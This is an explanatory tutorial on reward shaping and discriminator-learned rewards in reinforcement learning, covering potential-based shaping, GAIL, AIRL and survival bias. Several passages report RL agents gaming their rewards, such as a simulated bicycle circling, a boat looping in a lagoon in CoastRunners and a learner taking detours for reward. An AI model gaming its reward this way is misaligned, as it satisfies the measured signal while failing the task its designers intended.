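# Learned discriminator rewards and hand-specified reward shaping in reinforcement learning: exploration and exploitation

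## What are shaping rewards and discriminators?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the *agent*) acts, receives a number (the *reward*), and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that almost never receives a reward learns slowly or not at all. A common remedy is to add a second reward, called a *shaping reward*, that gives information along the way. A person can write the shaping reward as a formula, or it can come from a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns from examples to tell two sets of behaviour apart, typically good from bad. The discriminator's score then serves as the reward.

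### The vocabulary, with a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an object and put it in a bin. Ten times a second, its sensors measure the joint angles and the positions of the gripper, object and bin. These measurements are the *state*. Real sensors often miss things, but we assume here that they don't. The *action* is the motor command that the agent sends next. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or more often into a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting pose until the object lands in the bin or time runs out.

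The *outcome reward* defines the task. It is 1 at the step when the object lands in the bin and 0 at every other step, so a policy's expected total reward is its probability of success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) uses a reward of this form for its robot tasks. A reward this rare is called *sparse*, while one that carries information at most steps is called *dense*.

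The agent's objective is the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the current step to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, an agent that collects its reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the arm would have no reason to reach for the object, since reaching earns no reward by itself. Between these values, γ sets roughly how far ahead the agent plans. By Murphy's rule of thumb, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds at ten steps a second. If the arm needs ten seconds to reach the bin, success is then worth 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at the start of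 each episode.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onward. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible expected return.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) derives REINFORCE, one of the basic methods for using the return to update the policy. The agent runs some episodes. For each step, the algorithm computes the return that followed and adjusts the network's weights to make the action taken at that step more probable, in proportion to that return. Most current methods refine this procedure, for instance by subtracting an estimate of the state's value so that only better-than-expected results make an action more probable. The basic version is enough to show what goes wrong when rewards are sparse.

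### Two difficulties that "sparse reward" hides

If a robot arm has never succeeded at its task, every return is zero. REINFORCE multiplies each adjustment by the return, so the policy doesn't change until the arm first succeeds by chance, which may take a very long time. This is the problem of *exploration*. If the arm had only four possible motions and exactly one sequence of ten motions worked, random movement would find it about once in a million attempts. Real tasks usually allow many successful sequences, but they also need far more than ten steps. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning (2021)* gives the standard example of an agent that moves at random on a large grid with a single rewarding goal, where the returns are likely to be zero across everything the agent visits. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration (2018)* states the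 general rule that methods that optimise the policy directly tend to do well when random actions lead to some reward, and tend to fail when reward is sparse.

Now suppose that the arm does fumble the object into the bin, at step 100 of an episode. Every action along the way then has a positive return, whether or not it helped. Say the gripper closed on the object at step 40, which was crucial, and the elbow twitched at step 98, which made no difference. With γ = 0.99, the grasp gets a weight of 0.99⁶⁰, about 0.55, and the twitch gets 0.98. The twitch gets nearly twice as much credit as the grasp because it came later. This averages out over enough episodes, but it can take many because the estimates vary a lot from one batch of episodes to the next. Working out which earlier actions led to a later success or failure is the problem of *credit assignment*.

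The field has long treated exploration and credit assignment as separate topics. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the 1990s, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore listed the balance between exploring and exploiting as one central issue and learning from delayed reinforcement as another. The two are harder to separate in experiments, because a failure of either keeps the success rate low. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) distinguish them with a small game in which an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent needs exploration to get through the door for the first time, and credit assignment to learn from a successful episode that the key mattered.

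So if the agent's recorded experience already contains a reasonable number of successes and the policy still doesn't improve, exploration is no longer the bottleneck. But Pignatelli and colleagues call it a fundamental open question how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to converge. They also cite several studies in which standard algorithms failed to learn reliably from a few isolated successes, and in which replaying those successes more often improved learning considerably.

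Pignatelli and colleagues warn against confusing sparse rewards with *delayed* ones. If an arm sorts objects for a minute and then receives one point for each object in the bin, usually between five and ten, its reward is delayed. But the reward comes in every episode and varies with what the arm did, so the arm can learn a lot from it. A reward is sparse when only a few rare sequences of actions change it. The reward for the arm with one object and one bin is both sparse and delayed.

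A shaping reward may help with only one of the two difficulties. A reward for visiting unfamiliar places can lead the agent to a first success without helping to explain it. A classifier that compares successes with failures can help explain a success but can't help find the first one, because it needs a success before it can learn anything. The later sections therefore cover both whether each learned signal helps the agent find success and whether it helps the agent repeat it.

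### The arm with a hand-written reward

The simplest shaping reward for the arm is minus the distance in meters between the object and the bin. With the object 60 cm away, the arm receives −0.60 at each step, and at 55 cm it receives −0.55. The arm still receives the outcome reward of 1 for success. A random movement that brings the object a little closer earns slightly more than one that doesn't, so the policy can change before the arm has a complete success.

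But with this formula, the distance from object to bin doesn't change until the gripper moves the object, so until then the reward is the same whatever the arm does. The designer can add a second term for the distance between gripper and object. The arm may then hover over the object without closing its fingers, so the designer adds a bonus for grasping and has to decide how large to make it relative to the other terms. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) describes one such human-engineered reward, for opening a cabinet door in simulation, that had more than 100 lines of code, 10 candidate terms and a great many hand-tuned constants.

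Each new term can also change what the agent learns to do. An arm that drops the object 2 cm outside the bin receives −0.02 per step for the rest of the episode, which is nearly as good as landing it in the bin, except for the single point at the end. A restricted form called *potential-based shaping* adds only the discounted change in a score assigned to states, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A reward of minus the distance at every step does not have that form.

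### The arm with a learned reward

The learned version replaces the hand-written distance with a neural network called a discriminator. Suppose the arm has already completed 200 episodes, and the outcome reward has labelled 100 as successful and 100 as failed. The steps of the successful episodes are the *positives*, the behaviour to encourage, and the steps of the failed ones are the *negatives*. The discriminator takes in a state and an action and learns to estimate the probability that they came from a positive.

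The classifier's scores depend only on how often each state and action occurred in the successes and in the failures. Suppose the gripper held the object at step 40 in all 100 successes and in 25 of the failures. Of those 125 episodes, 100 succeeded, so a well-fitted classifier gives "holding the object at step 40" a probability of 0.8. An empty gripper at step 40 occurred only in failures, so it gets a score near zero. During policy training, the arm receives more reward for states and actions with higher scores (most methods convert the probability with a logarithm first). The arm therefore receives reward for the grasp when it happens, 60 steps before the object reaches the bin, even though no designer wrote a reward term for grasping.

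The main attraction of the approach is that "looks like a successful episode" tracks progress through the task, which is not the same as physical closeness. If the object lies on the far side of the table, the gripper must first move away from the bin to fetch it. A reward for keeping the gripper near the bin would penalize that move, whereas a discriminator would give it a high score if successful episodes contained it. The approach can also save a lot of labour. For the cabinet door, Mu and colleagues replaced the 100 lines with two yes-or-no checks (whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough) and learned the rest.

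The drawbacks are that someone has to supply the examples and that the classifier learns whatever separates the successful ones from the rest. If the object happened to start on the left of the table in most of the successful episodes, the classifier will give high scores to states with the object on the left, whether or not that position has anything to do with success.

### Which examples against which

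The word "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, an image-generation technique in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. In the earliest uses of the idea for rewards, the policy took the place of the forger. Researchers have since trained discriminators on quite different pairs of examples, and the choice of pair decides what the reward encourages. The main ones are these:

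- Demonstrations against the agent's own behaviour, where the positives are recordings of a person or another expert doing the task, so that the arm earns more the more it moves like the expert.
- Success states against other states, where the positives are snapshots of the finished job, such as pictures of an object lying in the bin.
- Successful against failed episodes, as in the example above, where every step of an attempt counts as a positive or a negative according to how the attempt ended.
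- The agent's best past episodes against its current ones, which needs no expert and turns the agent's own record into the model to imitate.
- New states against old ones, where a high score marks a situation that the arm has rarely or never been in, regardless of whether it is any good.

A classifier trained on success states differs from one trained on successful episodes. The first can tell an object in the bin from an object on the table, but it gives little guidance at the start of an episode, when everything looks equally unfinished. Mu and colleagues make this criticism, and Tsao and colleagues add that training such a classifier is in effect an attempt to learn the outcome reward. The classifier is therefore of little use to an arm that already has that reward. A classifier trained on whole episodes can score step 5 as well as step 95.

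The pairs also differ in what they require before they can produce a signal. Comparing new states with old ones requires only that the agent has moved. Demonstrations require an expert, and comparing successes with failures requires at least one success, either the agent's own or one from a demonstration.

### Two meanings of "exploit"

Writers on reinforcement learning use "exploit" in two unrelated senses, sometimes within a page of each other, as Roy does. In the older sense, to exploit is to use what already works, as opposed to exploring. Murphy describes a simple rule in which the agent exploits most of the time, by taking the action it currently rates best, and explores the rest of the time, by taking a random action. Paolo (2022) uses the older sense in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, where he separates the search for rewards from the exploitation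 of the rewards found.

In the other sense, exploiting a reward means increasing it without improving the outcome it was supposed to represent. This is usually called *reward hacking*. In Roy's example, an agent gets a small reward whenever it moves closer to its destination, and it learns to run in circles, collecting the reward on each lap without ever arriving. Learned rewards can be exploited too. Mu and colleagues note that when a classifier learns only from a fixed set of recordings, the policy can reach states that the recordings don't contain, where the score may be wrongly high. An arm would be exploiting its reward in the same way if it pushed every object to the left of the table because the successful examples happened to start there.

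From here on, "exploit" and "exploitation" mean gaming a reward. For the older sense, plain words will do: the agent repeats what has worked.

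## When do hand-specified shaping rewards change what the agent learns?

A hand-written shaping reward changes what the agent learns when the agent can earn more by putting off the task than by finishing it. For most shaping rewards, this depends on the sizes of the shaping and outcome rewards and on the discount factor. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem however large the shaping reward is. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not how soon the agent will find it.

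### A loop that is worth more than the goal

An agent starts in a corridor, five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects five step rewards, worth 4.90 after discounting, and the goal reward on its fifth step:

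4.90 + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects +1 on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

So an agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal. The best policy is to walk to within one step of the goal and move back and forth there, which gives a return of 51.7.

To make finishing the best choice, the designer could raise the goal reward to at least about 49 or cut the step reward to below about 0.2. Both figures depend on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.999, the largest safe step reward falls to about 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the original +1 does no harm, because pacing from the start earns only 5.3 and walking straight to the goal earns 10.7. A designer who tunes the reward and later raises the discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead can therefore bring the loop back without changing the reward.

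### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave a form of shaping that needs no such tuning. The designer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which assigns a number to each state. A higher number usually means a more promising state, though the theorem doesn't require it. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

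F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the outcome reward. The theorem says that the optimal policies with F are exactly the optimal policies without it.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line (mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*). After T steps only the two ends are left:

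γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the first of these terms is zero, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank. The same is true from any later state s, where shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s) and leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

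If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. If the episode ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state, whether the episode ends in success, failure or a time-out. Suppose the corridor had a ditch beside the goal, and falling in ended the episode. If the ditch had a high potential because it was close to the goal, an agent that fell in would keep that potential as a reward. Setting the potential there to zero removes this extra reward.

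The potential must be 0 at the goal, even if it rises from 5 to 9 on the way there, so the last step carries a shaping reward of −9. A designer who mistakes this for an error and changes it loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### The corridor again

For the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, which is already zero at the goal. From five steps away, a step forward now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns −0.95. The table gives the total return for three behaviours under four reward functions.

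| Reward | Straight to the goal | Pacing for ever | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step towards the goal | 14.5 | 50.3 | 0 |
| The same, and minus 1 for each step away | 14.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goal reward plus potential-based shaping | 14.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each value in the last row is the corresponding value in the first row plus 5.0, which is −Φ(s₀). Pacing still earns reward, but so does doing nothing, and walking to the goal still earns 9.6 more than either.

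The third row shows that penalizing steps away from the goal removes nearly all of the benefit of the loop. The reward in that row is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential-based form without γ. Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct form at every step, which is a small reward for being in a high-potential state. At γ = 0.99, it is one per cent of the state's potential per step. If the agent stays in one state forever, the discounted sum of these rewards equals the state's full potential, so the agent may prefer staying in a high-potential state to reaching a goal with a small reward.

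Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change to the reward that isn't potential-based will, in some environment, make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular task. A step reward of 0.1 in the corridor isn't potential-based, but it does no harm there because pacing earns far less than reaching the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. In practice, a designer who uses a reward that isn't potential-based has to check it against the task, as we did with the corridor.

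### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn even though it doesn't change the goal. For a family of methods that includes Q-learning, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this by showing that shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values.

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each its current estimate of the return that follows taking action a in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The size of the move depends on the gap between Q(s, a) and this target.

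Now compare two learners. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward, but each entry in its table starts at Φ(s). Give both the same experience. The first learner's gap is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and the second's, whose entries are all larger by the potential, is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

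These are equal, so both learners make the same update and their tables continue to differ by exactly Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, a learner that chooses by comparing the actions' values will make the same choice from either table. Wiewiora proved that the two learners behave indistinguishably under a broad category of such policies.

So for these methods, a potential is an initial guess at the values. It guides the agent early on, when the value table holds little else, and new experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess takes time to correct, which is why the course notes *Reward shaping* warn that potential-based shaping may lengthen learning as well as shorten it.

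How optimistic the guess is also matters. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal but a wall is in between, so it must first walk away to get around. If the potential is minus the distance, pushing against the wall earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = +0.01. This is more than the zero that the table holds for untried actions, so the agent keeps pushing until a random action takes it elsewhere. If we add 10 to the potential everywhere except at the goal, each push earns −0.09 instead. With a learning rate of 1, pushing then looks worse than stepping away after about a dozen pushes. The optimal policies are the same in both cases, but the second agent learns as if it had started with an estimate of 9 for its position, and each failed push lowers its estimate for pushing.

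Potential-based shaping does less for REINFORCE, because it lowers the return that weights each action by Φ(s), whichever action the agent took. This can reduce the noise in the updates but leaves their average unchanged. If the robot arm always starts in the same pose and has never succeeded, all its episodes have the same total return, however close it brought the object to the bin. The property that keeps shaping from changing which policy is best therefore also removes its guidance. Methods that learn from a few steps at a time and estimate the rest of the return do respond to the shaping reward as it arrives, at least until their estimates account for it.

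A designer can give REINFORCE some guidance again by keeping the potential at time-outs instead of setting it to zero. An arm that ends nearer the bin then receives more reward. But the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy no longer applies, so the designer must again compare the size of the shaping reward with that of the task reward.

### Failures on record

The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. According to the forum post *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent whenever it made progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles near the start because riding away carried no penalty. As in the corridor example, the agent could collect the reward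 repeatedly, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

The post reports a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller trained. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. The reward itself doesn't limit how often the robot can collect it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that weren't potential-based.

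*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game's own score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

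DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description is fair if the task is to finish the race, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing that the shaping could distort. If a designer had replaced the targets with only a potential-based reward for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would have earned the same as racing, because a potential-based reward on its own gives every policy the same return. The agent also needed a reward for crossing the finish line, since potential-based shaping only preserves the optimal policies of the reward it is added to, even if that reward is wrong.

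Rewards for being close to the goal can fail even without a loop. Suppose a robot stands 1 m from its goal, with a wall in between, and the way round takes 40 steps at an average distance of 2 m. The reward at each step is minus the distance, with γ = 0.99, and the episode ends at the goal. Standing at the wall for ever has a return of −100, while completing the detour has a return of about −66, so the detour is the best policy, as intended. But if the robot goes halfway, turns back and then stays at the wall, it spends 40 steps at the greater distance without ending the episode, and its return is about −133. Every attempt that falls short has a lower return than staying put, and a new policy's attempts nearly always fall short. Standing at the wall is therefore a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves.

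This failure comes from how the agent learns, so it would remain even if the objective were correct. One remedy, sibling rollouts, runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run helps estimate where the policy gets stuck, and the reward then encourages the agent to approach the goal while avoiding those places. The designer still supplies only a measure of distance, and the agent's behaviour provides the information about the wall.

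### What a good shaping term can save

Hand-written shaping can help enormously when the designer knows something about the task, and these failures are little evidence of how often it helps. In the earlier example of an arm with four possible motions, only one sequence of ten motions works, and random movement finds it about once in a million attempts. Suppose the designer adds a reward for getting the first five motions right. Random movement finds those five in about 1,024 attempts. If the arm then repeats them reliably and searches for the other five, it needs about another 1,024, for a total of roughly two thousand attempts instead of a million.

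If the arm gets a signal after every correct motion, it makes at most three wrong tries at each of the ten positions, so it fails at most 30 times before it succeeds. Each extra position adds at most three failed attempts, whereas without the signal it multiplies the number of possible sequences. But a designer who can reward every correct motion already knows the correct sequence. Rewarding a single subgoal is more realistic and still provides most of the reduction in failed attempts.

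The ideal potential Φ is the optimal value of each state, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. Klassen (2016) explains in lecture slides on the theorem why this potential makes learning easy. In the corridor, the optimal value is 9.61 at five steps from the goal, 9.70 at four and 9.51 at six. The shaped reward is then zero for a step forward, about −0.10 for standing still and about −0.19 for a step back. The agent can tell a good action from a bad one by the next reward alone, so the credit-assignment problem disappears. Finding the optimal values amounts to solving the task, so nobody has them in advance, but a rough version may be enough. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals, and found that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. A network can also learn the potential, which makes potential-based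 shaping useful as a safeguard for learned rewards.

The other advantage of a hand-written reward is that a person can read it. If the bicycle rides in circles, the designer can see that the reward has a term for approaching the goal but none for moving away from it, and can add the missing term. The designer can also find the fault before training by comparing the returns of the behaviour they want and a behaviour they fear, as in the corridor example.

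However, designers often miss such faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and found near-universal flaws. Experts had written these reward functions and other experts could read them, but evidently that didn't guarantee that anyone had done the arithmetic. Knox and colleagues could find the flaws on paper because the functions were readable.

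A learned reward is much harder to check in this way, because it is encoded in the weights of a network. In its post on the boat race, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one way to avoid hand-specifying a reward. It also considered inferring a reward function from many similar games, but warned that a neural network used for this could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. The designer would have to find such regions by testing, or wait for the agent to find them.

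## How does a discriminator's output become a reward?

A discriminator outputs a probability, and most methods use a logarithm to turn it into a reward. The several ways to do this all give higher rewards to more expert-like steps, but they differ in whether a typical step earns a positive or a negative reward. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, that difference can matter more than what the discriminator has learned.

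### The classifier estimates a ratio

Let P(x) be how often a state and action x occurs among the positives, and Q(x) how often it occurs among the negatives. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of each. Its usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives a score of log D(x) for each positive and log(1 − D(x)) for each negative, and training raises the average score. The contribution of one particular x to that average is proportional to

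P(x) log D(x) + Q(x) log(1 − D(x))

A sufficiently flexible network can choose D separately for every x. The expression is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when P/D = Q/(1 − D), so

D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) includes this result for image generation, where P describes the real pictures and Q the fakes. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator and gives the log-odds:

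log(D/(1 − D)) = log(P/Q)

In the earlier example, the arm is holding the object at step 40 in 100% of the successes and 25% of the failures. The classifier's probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which is the ratio of those two percentages. The log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39.

This makes it possible to reward an agent for resembling the positives without a model of how probable each state is. Such a model is hard to build for camera images or dozens of joint angles, but a classifier only has to tell which of two sets an example came from. The formula also holds for any pair of sets, including the successes and failures used in success visitation matching.

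It needs enough data and applies only where x occurs in at least one of the two sets. If P and Q are both zero at x, then x contributes nothing to the objective, so D(x) can take any value.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses such a classifier to imitate an expert. The agent has recordings of the expert but receives no outcome reward and can't ask for more recordings.

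The simplest approach to this problem is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to output the expert's recorded action in each recorded state. Small errors can take the policy into states that the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. An alternative, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Many such methods are slow because they retrain the policy each time they revise the reward.

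Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose visitation distribution is close to the expert's. The measure of closeness depends on the penalty applied to candidate reward functions. They chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Up to a constant, this divergence is the best score a classifier can reach when trying to tell the two distributions apart. Training a classifier can therefore replace the search for a reward function.

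The resulting method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy runs some episodes.
2. The discriminator updates its weights, with the expert's steps as positives and the policy's steps as negatives.
3. The policy receives −log(1 − D) at each step and makes a small update towards higher return.

(Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a step came from the learner, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formulas.)

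The discriminator has to keep training as the policy changes. Suppose the expert spends 60% of its time at a workbench and 40% at a shelf, while the policy spends 30% and 70%. The log-odds, which serve as the reward, are 0.69 at the workbench and −0.56 at the shelf, so the policy shifts towards the workbench. If the discriminator were frozen, the policy would end up spending all its time there, because the workbench would always give the higher reward. If the discriminator instead updates when the policy has reached 90% and 10%, the log-odds become −0.41 and 1.39, and the policy shifts back towards the shelf. The rewards are equal only when the policy matches the expert's 60% and 40%.

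Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained on each task's true reward. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert every time, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task.

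GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the simulator. Ho and Ermon report that it took about as much as training the experts from the true reward. The learned reward therefore removed the need to write a reward function, but learning was no faster than it would have been with a good hand-written one.

### Why a converged discriminator is no use to a new agent

When the policy matches the expert, P equals Q, and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere the policy and expert go, so every step gets the same reward. A new agent trained from scratch with a saved copy of this discriminator would get the same reward for reaching towards the object as for waving its arm about. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

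Training usually stops before the policy matches the expert perfectly, so the saved discriminator retains some information about how the last policy differed from the expert. Those differences may have little to do with what an untrained policy needs to learn.

The reward can also go flat at the other extreme. If the policy is so unlike the expert that the classifier separates them perfectly, D is near zero for everything the policy does, and so is −log(1 − D). *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes this failure and a related one, in which the reward keeps changing because the discriminator does. When its experiments held the policy fixed and continued training the discriminator, the discriminator's predictions had high variance. GAIL therefore works best between the two extremes, when the policy is close enough to the expert for the classifier to make some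 mistakes.

### AIRL: separating the reward from the potential

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would outlast the training run. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, restricts the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to action a in state s. The policy already supplies this probability, so the network only has to learn f. The log-odds are f − log π(a|s), and the policy receives them as its reward.

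When the policy matches the expert, D is still 1/2, but now this means that exp(f) equals π(a|s). So f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and it can still differ between actions even though D is constant. In the framework that Fu and colleagues use, which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, f equals the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the expert's average from that state.

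An advantage is a good reward for training another agent in the same environment, but it can mislead an agent if the environment changes. In the corridor example, with five steps to go, the command "forward" has an advantage of zero and "back" about −0.19 (leaving out the reward for variety). Suppose someone swaps the motor wires, so that "back" now moves the agent towards the goal. But the learned reward still penalises "back", so the agent stays away from the goal.

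The trouble is that the demonstrations alone can't tell a reward r from r plus a potential-based shaping term, since both have the same optimal policies. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part with h has the form of potential-based shaping, and g is meant to be the reward. In the version for changed environments, g depends only on the state, so it can't just encode the expert's actions. Fu and colleagues proved that g then recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value of each state, both up to a constant. The optimal value is the ideal potential, as the last section explained, so in this case AIRL learns both the task reward and the best shaping for it. The proof assumes that each action in a given state always has the same result, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the environment's states are sufficiently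 connected.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's learned reward by changing the environment after learning it. They shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 by learning to turn and crawl with the hind legs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward therefore still worked for the changed body, but the policy trained on it scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

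Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to one reason for such losses. Rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large motor commands, which a state-only reward can't represent. They also argue that the learned h has little effect on the recovered reward, so AIRL doesn't get the full benefit of shaping.

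The theory has another gap, because Fu and colleagues treat the unknown constant in g as harmless even though it can affect when the agent ends an episode. A positive constant encourages the agent to continue, and a negative one encourages it to stop. The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long.

### The same probability, three rewards

The same issue affects every conversion from D to a reward. The table compares the three common ones. The last two columns assume γ = 0.99 and D fixed at 0.5, which means the classifier provides no information.

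| Reward | In terms of P and Q | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.9 | Return if the episode ends after ten steps | Return if it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + P/Q) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.6 | 69 |
| log D | −log(1 + Q/P) | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −6.6 | −69 |
| Log-odds | log(P/Q) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |

All three rank individual steps in the same order, but the rewards differ in sign. The sign matters because the agent receives zero for every step after the episode ends. With −log(1 − D), even the least expert-like step has a positive reward, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, an effect the literature calls *survival bias*. With log D, every reward is negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode, which is called *termination bias*.

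Either bias can happen to suit the task. A walking robot's episode typically ends when it falls, so rewarding longer episodes encourages it to stay upright. But if a robot arm's episode ends when the object lands in the bin, the same reward encourages the arm to hold the object over the bin and never let go.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a detour has a higher return than the expert's route, even though the discriminator is optimal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both sets, so D = 1/2 and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves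 back, so the reward for that move is zero. At γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's.

This is the corridor loop again, except that the reward for steps towards the goal is now learned.

### How much of the success comes from the sign

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. With no demonstrations and no information from the discriminator, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

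They then used two tasks where speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and 600 demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

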